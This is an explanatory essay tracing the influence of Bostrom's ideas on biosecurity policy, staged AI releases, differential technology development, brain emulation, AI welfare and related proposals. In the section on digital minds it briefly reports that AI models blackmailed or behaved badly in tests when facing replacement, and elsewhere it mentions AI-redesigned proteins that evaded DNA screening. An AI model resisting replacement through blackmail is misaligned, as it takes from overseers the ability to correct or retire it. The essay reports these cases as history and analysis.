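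The US government has mostly tried to control which experiments it funds, to avoid later disputes about the results. Its rules grew out of the National Research Council's 2004 Fink report, which listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. By 2014, federal policy required this scrutiny only for research that both fell into one of the seven categories and used an organism on an official list. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that hazardous work could easily fall outside both lists.

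A 2024 U.S. policy covered both research that could be misused and pathogens that might cause pandemics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to suspend or end some projects. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes an organism more harmful.

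The policy bars federal funding for research that aims at certain dangerous results, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. It can apply to any biological agent, listed or not. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), borderline projects can still get funding if they pass several reviews, including one by an independent government-wide body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

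Independent review of borderline cases is a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse because it takes the decision away from the most optimistic laboratory. But there is no sign that officials got the idea from Bostrom. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, notes that most of the policy's categories go back to the Fink report (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Bostrom published "Information Hazards" seven years after that report. Suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory is also a much more likely reason for the 2025 order than any philosopher's writing.

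The University of Oxford's 2014 account of the influence of Bostrom's work, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, lists his paper "Information Hazards" among the underlying research. It reports that a presidential bioethics commission cited Bostrom several times at a meeting. It doesn't name a publication rule that the paper changed, though Oxford had every reason to mention one.

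Scientists have given the new policy mixed reviews. Even some who want stricter regulation fear that its vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy takes effect in mid-November and that others expect it to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The wording is vague partly because the policy replaces the lists with a general test. Such a test can cover dangerous work that nobody thought to list, but every biologist has to guess what an official will consider dangerous.

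### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists faced a version of Bostrom's problem when they warned in *Science* about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life consistently uses one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and asked that nobody try. One of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

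The 38 researchers who warned about mirror organisms drew attention to a very dangerous possibility, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning. This is easier to defend than publishing a recipe, because they were trying to get every capable laboratory to hold back, and scientists are unlikely to give up a promising project without hearing the reasons. Publicity was also less risky while the technology needed to make the organisms was years away. At least one of the 38, Esvelt, knew the literature on information hazards. Wain-Hobson reports that a footnote in the 2026 policy extends the federal ban to the creation of mirror organisms.

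### Restricted access to scientific data

Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are requesting the genes for a dangerous germ or toxin. In 2018 Esvelt complained that most firms fell outside the existing system. He proposed checking nearly all orders, using encryption to keep them confidential.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with co-authors from DNA companies and other organisations, reported in *Science* that AI programs could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening of DNA orders often missed them. Before publishing, the Microsoft researchers warned the screening companies about the problem and helped them fix much of it. This was similar to giving defenders early access to an AI model.

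Wittmann and his co-authors published their main findings but gave the sensitive data and some of the computer code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS reviews each applicant's identity, employer and purpose, and grants different levels of access depending on how hazardous the material is. This "tiered access" is meant to avoid the mistake in the botulinum case by letting qualified outsiders check the work. But scientists without a well-known employer may find it harder to gain access, and people without access have to trust the reviewers.

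The evidence of influence is good here. Microsoft described the data as an information hazard. Seven years earlier, Lewis and colleagues had recommended verifying who gets such information, and Piers Millett, one of those colleagues, now runs IBBIS. Computer security experts had long told software makers about flaws before publishing them, so the Microsoft team might have warned the companies anyway. People who had worked with Bostrom had more influence on the tiers and the reviewing body than on that warning.

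### GPT-2 and the malicious-use report

AI researchers had much less experience with secrecy. They usually posted their papers and code online for anyone to use, and many considered this a matter of principle. In February 2018, 26 authors from Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre, OpenAI and elsewhere questioned this practice in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence". They described how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, propaganda and physical attacks. Their suggestions included assessing the risks of some research before publication and sharing some results only with trusted organisations.

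A year later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. It released only a small version at first, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Other programmers could train a similar model themselves, so OpenAI's caution would work only if they were cautious too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built what he believed was a copy and planned to publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere he decided not to, partly because he wanted to support the habit of pausing before a release. That August two graduates of Brown University released their own version because they thought GPT-2 was so easy to copy that holding back would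 achieve little. Leahy had done what the principle of conformity recommends, but the other team's release undid the effect of his decision.

The University of Cambridge attributes OpenAI's decision to the malicious-use report, saying the company delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" (CSER is the Cambridge centre). But this wording doesn't show that the report caused the delay, since OpenAI might have delayed publication anyway. The only supporting evidence Cambridge lists is a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, rather than from anyone at OpenAI.

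OpenAI had also been moving in this direction for some time. In January 2016, two years before the report, Sutskever wrote an email in favour of becoming less open. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The charter came out two months after the report, which left little time for the report to have changed OpenAI's position.

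The recommendation came partly from people at OpenAI, so it is also misleading to call it Cambridge's. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, and Dario Amodei, who led much of its research, co-wrote the report. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was at Oxford when it appeared and had joined OpenAI by the time of GPT-2. Some of the people who recommended more caution in 2018 therefore practised it themselves in 2019. The report may have helped them to agree on a method and explain it publicly. Without it, OpenAI would probably still have held back some model around then, though perhaps with less discussion of why.

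Cambridge has a better claim to have influenced what came next, because its researchers worked with the Partnership on AI on guidance for the whole field. In 2021 the coalition recommended that researchers say more about the risks of their work, that their managers consider these risks early, and that conferences review especially risky papers separately. The coalition had no power to enforce these recommendations.

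### The case for openness

Many AI researchers objected to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Some thought it was a publicity stunt for a model that wasn't very dangerous. Others complained that they couldn't check the company's claims or build defences without access to the model. They also worried that if secrecy became normal, only rich companies would be able to study the most powerful systems.

OpenAI's defenders could answer that it had published a paper and a small working version of the model, and had given some outside researchers the larger versions to study. They could also point out that waiting too long is easier to correct than releasing too soon, since a company can still release a model later but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied. The lack of obvious misuse doesn't settle the argument, because the model may have been harmless or the delay may have given people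 time to prepare.

This defence works for a delay of nine months but is weaker if the company never publishes. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who warned that people with access to secrets gain status from them and then find reasons to keep them. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a service that it controlled and planned to charge for. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for not explaining how it had built the model. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, and the company has an obvious interest in emphasising safety. IBBIS can also make bad decisions about access, but it doesn't have a competing product to protect.

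## Developing protective technology first

Withholding a dangerous discovery gains time, but someone else will probably make it later. In 2002 Bostrom suggested using that time to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. Funders now use the idea, and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ether, has built a political programme on it. AI companies follow a similar policy when they give defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, though they may have got the idea elsewhere.

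### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on tiny robots that can copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. However, people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps which comes first. He therefore recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

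In 2009 he called the underlying assumption the "technology completion conjecture". It holds that unless scientific and technological progress effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares this with the history of bans and finds none that was completely effective. Bans still tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition and human cloning the second. Encryption met neither, and American efforts to limit its spread in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy.

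The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that the locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. This is compatible with Bostrom's strategy, because a ban that eventually fails may still delay a technology until there is a defence against it.

One of Bostrom's examples was biotechnology, where he wanted vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors to be developed before biological weapons. Suppose that in 20 years it becomes easy to design a dangerous pathogen, and that good sensors and fast vaccines arrive five years later. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 percent in each of those five years, and the defences then end the danger, the chance of an attack during the gap is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. The table shows how this changes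 if research speeds up or slows down.

| Change | Easy pathogen design | Defences | Gap | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 years | 10% |
| Defences three years sooner | Year 20 | Year 22 | 2 years | 4% |
| Pathogen design three years later | Year 23 | Year 25 | 2 years | 4% |
| Both three years sooner | Year 17 | Year 22 | 5 years | 10% |
| All research twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | 2.5 years | 5% |

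Speeding up the defences helps as much as slowing down pathogen design, and nobody has to prevent either invention permanently. Bringing both inventions forward by the same number of years doesn't change the gap between them, which is roughly why Bostrom called developments that help attack and defence alike "neutral". But if all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks, and the world spends less time in danger.

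In 2002, Bostrom used this last argument to name superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, because it would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the period between dangerous robots and the defences against them. He acknowledged its dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them eventually. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, in which case that period could lengthen. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. People in AI safety now usually apply Bostrom's principle by trying to advance safety methods faster than AI's capabilities, which reverses one of his main applications of it.

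### Advice for funders

In *Differential technology development* (2022), published twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to turn the rule into advice for governments and philanthropists. They started from climate policy, where governments had deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to replace dirtier ones. They advised funders to consider a whole portfolio of technologies and ask which could make the others less dangerous.

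Sandberg divides protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies, such as electronic locks on nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it does without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk.

A funder can use this advice only if they can predict a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandberg thinks money makes the most difference in neglected fields, where researchers learn a lot from the first studies, and in technologies that already have a working core to improve. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by almost 90 percent, so early buyers and funders can make the panels affordable for everyone else sooner.

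Sandberg also sees a hopeful side to the unilateralist's curse, the problem that one person's mistake can be enough to release something dangerous. A useful project likewise needs only one willing funder. If each of ten funders independently has a 30 percent chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. But having many funders also makes it more likely that at least one backs a dangerous project that looks protective.

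This work is much better evidence that Bostrom's circle wanted to spread the idea than that governments had adopted it. Several co-authors had worked at his institute, and Open Philanthropy paid for Jonas Sandbrink's doctorate. In the EA Forum post announcing the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that people had discussed the concept widely, but "within a limited community". They wanted to reach researchers and policymakers outside it.

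Sandbrink and colleagues made their proposal more modest over time. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By December 2023, they were calling it a "consideration", one way to generate options that officials would then examine more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), drops Bostrom's term from the title and abstract. The new name may appeal more to officials, but those who adopt it may not know that the concept started with a paper on human extinction.

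### Buterin's decentralised version

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin responded the following month with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but argued that the direction of technology matters too. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because people spent decades trying to make them so. Buterin didn't think the profit motive alone would produce such results.

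Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", a movement for accelerating technology in general. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, differential or democratic. He told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He also used the earlier argument from instrumental convergence to explain why a superintelligent AI might kill everyone.

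Buterin's politics are very different from Bostrom's. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because it would make regulations easier to enforce. He was also willing to let a powerful country use force against one that refused to control a dangerous enough technology. Buterin fears that AI could let a tiny elite watch a whole population and stay in power forever. Unchained quotes him objecting to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Such a regime would come close to the permanent world dictatorship that Bostrom himself counted as an existential disaster, so each could accuse the other of neglecting part of the problem.

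Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how decentralised defence might work in a 2042 pandemic. People carry pocket devices that test the air for the virus, good ventilation already slows its spread, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. When an alarm sounds, about 60 percent of people put on a mask, and stay at home if they test positive, which in this scenario is enough to end the outbreak without lockdowns. As in Bostrom's example, this defence depends on sensors and vaccines arriving in time, but it doesn't require a competent or honest central authority.

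Critics in AI safety replied that all this might take 50 years, while superintelligence might be only about six years away. Buterin found this the most compelling objection and considered ways to slow down dangerous AI. He preferred legal liability. The owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe would also be liable, which would encourage everyone to secure their computers. If liability wasn't enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies signed a permit every week.

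The proposal centralises a lot of power for a philosophy that favours decentralisation. Buterin answered that the permits would apply to every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't favour a friend or shut down a single enemy. They could still shut down everyone, and he accepted that risk only for a critical period. He had started with the part of Bostrom's rule about speeding up protective technology, and short timelines led him to the other part, slowing down dangerous technology.

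### Who pays for protection

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to build a "gatekeeper" that can check another AI system before people rely on it. The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of, say, a power grid to prove that the system's actions stay within agreed limits. ARIA wants AI to meet the kind of safety standards people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The gatekeeper is a safety technology in Sandberg's sense, and the programme fits Bostrom's rule well. But the comparison with aircraft comes from safety engineering, a much older field whose reasons for testing machines before use don't depend on a theory of existential risk.

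Coefficient Giving expects to commit far more, with over a billion dollars going to AI safety and related work in 2026 alone. It probably knew Sandbrink's argument, since it paid for his doctorate under its old name, and its worry that very powerful AI may arrive soon is a reason to care about which technologies are developed first. But any donor with that worry would have hurried even without Bostrom's paper.

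The clearest adoption by name is on a smaller scale. An interview page from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, directs listeners to "def/acc", a programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) complain that d/acc "has a funding problem" and needs better ways to identify what reduces harm. They had an interest in saying so, because they published through Gitcoin, which organises funding for such projects. But many defences are hard to sell for a profit because they also protect people who don't pay for them, as clean air in a public building does.

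### Early access for defenders

In 2026, AI companies began to control who got access to their models first. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected companies and open-source developers instead of the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities.

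This resembles the second row of the table, except that the companies are changing who gets a tool first rather than which tool exists first. Their approach is sensible when attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. A few months' head start helps only if the defenders repair the flaws they find and their customers install the repairs before a rival releases a comparable model.

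Bostrom's influence is doubtful here, because a company with a model that finds thousands of flaws could reach the same policy by following the usual practice in computer security. People at both companies knew the literature on existential risk, which may have made them more willing to delay a product. Without that literature, they would probably still have warned software makers, if only to avoid blame for a wave of attacks.

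Early access also conflicts with d/acc. Buterin wants defensive technology to be "open and available to everyone", according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. Under the companies' policy, a private company decides who counts as a defender, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a neglected program may have to wait. An open release would give them the model immediately, but it would also give it to criminals. A staged release also doesn't protect anyone while a company is still testing its models, as Hugging Face learned in July.

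### When protection is also a threat

The hardest problem for all these policies is deciding which technologies are protective. Nielsen says that well-informed people often call the same technology "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive. He gives these examples:

| Technology | How it might protect | How it might endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike | They deter attack | They can destroy another country |
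| A missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner may feel safe enough to strike first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They could help people keep up with AI | Companies or governments could use them to control people |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker can immunise its own side before releasing a germ |
| Geoengineering | It could limit global warming | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon |

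Nielsen thinks these objections matter because funders increasingly give money on the basis of the idea. He still considers vaccines protective on balance, and thinks it is often reasonably clear whether existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are protective. But Bostrom's rule is meant for technologies that don't exist yet.

One way round the problem is to choose designs that are hard to misuse. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, recommends technologies that work only when used for defence. An air filter comes close, since it is hard to use in an attack, while a superintelligent adviser is at the other extreme. Funders who followed this advice strictly would have fewer technologies to choose from, but they could be more confident in those that qualified.

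Even experts often fail to predict how people will use a technology. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it to build a stealth bomber. A charity with a few biologists on its staff can't expect to predict military uses much better than military censors did during the Cold War.

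Sandberg replies that some predictions are easier than others. Physicists knew that an atomic bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one before anyone had built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Forecasters also do better when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He admits the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. This is a serious limitation because AI, the technology people most want to apply it to, is general-purpose.

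Funders can also ask narrower questions about a biology proposal. NTI's *Risky Business* describes guidance that has them ask whether the pathogen could spread widely, whether the research could make it more dangerous, and how good the laboratory's safety record is. A programme officer can answer these questions without predicting the next 50 years of biotechnology. But the questions are more useful for identifying dangerous experiments than for identifying which harmless-looking projects will turn out to matter, so Nielsen wants independent groups to keep reassessing whatever funders have labelled protective.

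The rule is easiest to apply when experts know exactly what they are defending against. Large quantum computers, once built, will be able to break nearly all current encryption. Google and the National Security Agency are among those working to replace it before then, and Sandberg calls this a clear example of differential technology development. They would almost certainly be doing this without Bostrom's influence, because the agency has to protect government secrets and Google its customers' data.

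## Ideas that were taken up late, little or not at all

Histories of influence mention the ideas discussed so far because each eventually led to something outside Bostrom's circle that at least resembled it. Ideas that nobody used leave no laws, grants or experiments to trace, so a history that covers only the successes makes conceptual work look more useful than it is.

### Counting the failures

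Suppose an institute develops 50 ideas at the same cost. Five are worth 20 times what they cost, and the rest are worth nothing. A historian who studies only those five will report a return of 20 to 1. The return on all 50 ideas is 2 to 1, which is still good but a tenth of what the historian reported.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute produced far more than people remember. Sandberg reports 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 technical reports, which include "Racing to the Precipice" but also "Indefinite survival through backup copies" and "Happiness and Industry 4.0". The list omits most of the institute's journal papers, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it, but it is a fairer sample of the institute's work than a list of famous concepts.

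Even widely cited work may have little later influence. The ethics of human enhancement was the institute's main subject at first, and other scholars often cited the institute's papers on it. But by about 2010 the staff had concluded that the field was likely to have only a minor impact. According to Sandberg, the academic debate had also settled into fairly fixed positions.

He partly defends a low success rate by arguing that in many fields the best option is worth many times more than the second best, so one great success could make up for dozens of failures. But then nearly all the value depends on a few cases, and a historian who overestimates their effects will overestimate the total. The five ideas below are also a biased sample, because all of them were memorable enough for Sandberg to include in his history.

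### Brain emulation

In May 2007 the institute invited experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to Oxford to discuss what it would take to copy a brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap. A laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and scan them with a microscope. Software would trace every neuron through the slices, and a computer would run the resulting model, connected to a simulated body. Unlike a simulation, which only has to reproduce a brain's outward behaviour, an emulation as the paper defines it must also reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour.

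The plan to emulate brains depends on "scale separation", meaning that brains have a level below which the details don't matter. An emulation could then ignore everything smaller, just as a programmer can emulate an old computer by copying how it processes ones and zeros, without modelling its electrons. Without scale separation, emulation may be impossible. In an informal poll, most participants thought a model would need individual neurons, and perhaps their electrical and chemical states, but not single molecules.

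Sandberg and Bostrom also set milestones. Researchers would emulate a worm, then an insect or snail that could learn, then a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. They could train an animal before scanning its brain, then check whether the emulation remembered the training. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. They expected commercial demand to improve computers, but saw little support for the specialised work of handling brain slices and identifying synapses, the connections between neurons.

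Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) assessed the progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Most of the figures in the table below come from that report. The male fly figure comes from a Tom's Hardware article, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, about a map released in September 2026.

| Task | Around 2008 | By 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete wiring maps | A worm with 302 neurons | Fruit flies: about 140,000 neurons in a female brain, over 166,000 in a male's brain and nerve cord |
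| Cost of reconstructing a neuron | About $16,500, for the original worm map | About $100, for young zebrafish |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand |

Recording what neurons do has proved harder than mapping them. The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* reports that the most complete recordings cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch each signal. A wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. Researchers still don't know how much of this they could work out from scans alone, a question raised in the roadmap.

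In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly. In its video a virtual fly walks, cleans its head and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and the new part was the connection to a simulated body. The model gives every neuron the same electrical properties and sets the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

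Neuroscientists objected to the word "upload". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a forum post, asks how the model controlled a body without the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and quotes a neuroscientist who wanted more than "cool visuals". The September map included this nerve cord, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) points out that the fly in one popular video had trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Carboncopies, a brain emulation group, wants the field to agree on criteria for success. The 2008 roadmap contains some, but Eon's fly does not meet its insect milestone, which requires learning.

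The roadmap clearly influenced the small field of brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues adopted its distinction between simulation and emulation, and measured progress from its publication. But they estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulating brains. Neuroscientists wanted wiring maps for their own research and would have made most of them even if Sandberg and Bostrom had not written the roadmap.

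Emulation is late mainly because the technology is difficult. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that checking the traced neurons alone would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now suggests about five years and 100 million dollars, partly because AI can do much of the checking. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. AI, which the roadmap described as harder to forecast than emulation, arrived first and is now speeding up brain mapping. This weakens the argument that emulation could provide a safer route to machine intelligence, because people may have to deal with superintelligence before anyone can emulate a mouse.

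### The moral status of digital minds

An emulated person might be able to suffer, and so might an AI that is not copied from a brain. In a 2011 paper on the ethics of AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a mind has the same moral status as a human one if it functions the same way and has the same conscious experiences, whatever it is made of.

Ten years later Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered minds that might matter more than human ones. "Super-beneficiaries" would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, for instance because they ran a thousand times as fast and fitted a thousand years of pleasant experience into one year. The interests of "super-patients" would count for more than ours. If such minds are possible, a society that tried to maximise welfare might have to give them almost everything. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt that welfare is all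 that matters.

In "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" (2022), Bostrom and Shulman made more practical suggestions. The following year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed assessing AI systems for consciousness by checking for 14 properties derived from the leading scientific theories. One theory describes a limited-capacity "global workspace" that broadcasts its contents to the rest of the mind. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so their method can't persuade anyone who thinks a mind needs a living body.

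In 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare, and in April 2025 it announced a research programme on it. That August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it made commitments about models it retires. These measures resemble the 2022 proposals but are narrower.

| Question | Bostrom and Shulman, 2022 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should developers keep? | Enough to rebuild the most advanced AIs, ideally with the final state of each running copy | The weights of publicly released models, meaning the numbers set by training |
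| For how long? | Permanently | At least as long as the company exists |
| Why? | So that people could one day revive the AIs and improve their lives | The models' possible welfare, but also safety, research and users' attachment to them |
| How should the AI's interests count? | Someone at the company should represent them | Staff interview a model before retiring it, but don't promise to do what it asks |

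The difference in the first row could matter a great deal, because weights preserve what all copies of a model share but not what happened in any one conversation. If each conversation is a separate subject with its own experiences, Anthropic is preserving something more like a genome than a person. The 2022 rationale in the table also lacked the safety reason. Anthropic noted that its models had sometimes behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, as in the blackmail experiment, and hoped that a gentler retirement would give them less reason to do so. In early 2026 it kept the retired Claude Opus 3 available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, after the model expressed interest in one in its interview.

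People connected with the earlier research helped to bring its ideas to the company. Long had led the Oxford institute's programme on digital minds, Sandberg writes, and later founded a research group on AI welfare with Fish. Public interest might have led the company to start a similar programme anyway. In 2022 a Google engineer said, independently of the Oxford research, that Google's chatbot was sentient, and many users have grown fond of particular models. Such interest could have produced a vague policy of kindness, but a promise to store retired models is more specific and looks more like the 2022 proposal.

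The delay was mostly due to missing technology, since hardly anyone worried about the welfare of software before it could hold a conversation. Some people also resist the idea itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was running Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that work on AI welfare was premature and would encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. He may be right that it would encourage this belief. But if some future system can suffer, a company that waits for proof may already have run millions of copies of it.

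### The anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias also affects estimates of how likely catastrophes are. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described one form of it, which they called the anthropic shadow. If a disaster usually leaves nobody to study it, people who look back will find fewer such disasters in their past than the true risk would predict.

Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 0.5 probability of some catastrophe that leaves no observers 90 percent of the time. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and observers remain on 50 of them. Another 500 planets escape. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50 have the catastrophe in their history, or about 9 percent. Their scientists might conclude that it had a probability of 0.09, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if the event has probability *P* and leaves observers with probability *Q*, the share of surviving histories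 that contain it is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

When *Q* is close to zero, so is this share, however likely the catastrophe was.

The arithmetic is correct, but critics such as Christopher King and Jessica Taylor, writing on LessWrong in 2023, dispute what an observer should conclude from it. Suppose one theory gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, and an observer finds no trace of it. Among planets with observers, 91 percent would show no trace under the first theory and 99.5 percent under the second, so finding none hardly helps her choose between the theories.

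But observers exist on 55 percent of planets under the first theory and 95.5 percent under the second. If she also counts her own existence as evidence, a clean record favours the lower risk by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. An indestructible astronomer watching her planet from outside would get the same ratio, so the shadow disappears.

Defenders can reply that an observer could never have observed her own absence, so her existence should not count as evidence. Leslie's story about a firing squad suggests otherwise. Fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, who could not have observed his own death but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Whether the observer's existence counts depends on how to reason about one's own existence, which philosophers also dispute in the doomsday argument.

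In 2005, before the 2010 paper, Max Tegmark and Bostrom applied a related idea to disasters that could destroy a whole planet, such as one set off by a physics experiment. Earth's survival alone is little evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody lives on a destroyed planet. But if they were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's fairly late formation to calculate that natural disasters of this kind strike less than once in a billion years. Sandberg says that later researchers at the institute also applied the anthropic shadow to the risk of nuclear war.

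There is less sign that the idea was used outside the institute. In its 2014 account of Bostrom's influence, the University of Oxford mentions that the 2010 paper won a prize from the journal that published it, but names no official risk assessment that used it. Assessors seldom need the correction. Astronomers can count asteroids directly, and craters on the Moon remain even if people on Earth die. New technologies have no long record to correct. The idea has been little used because it is disputed and seldom changes a practical estimate, not because it lacked advocates or would burden anyone much.

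### The windfall clause

A company that built superintelligence could become richer than any company in history. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that firms could promise in advance to share any profits above a very high level with humanity. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the institute developed this idea into the windfall clause, a binding commitment to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. They suggested about 1 percent of world output as a possible threshold.

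Suppose world output is 110 trillion dollars and a clause takes 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of that, or 1.1 trillion dollars. A firm that earned 1 trillion dollars in a year would owe nothing, and one that earned 2.1 trillion would owe 200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped firms would agree because no company has ever earned close to the threshold. The promise costs nothing today and may please employees, customers and governments.

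The commitment becomes more expensive as it becomes more relevant. If a firm thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing 200 billion dollars, the expected cost is 200 million. If the chance rises to 1 in 10, the expected cost is 20 billion, and shareholders will notice. Signatures were therefore easiest to get early on, when hardly anyone was asking for them.

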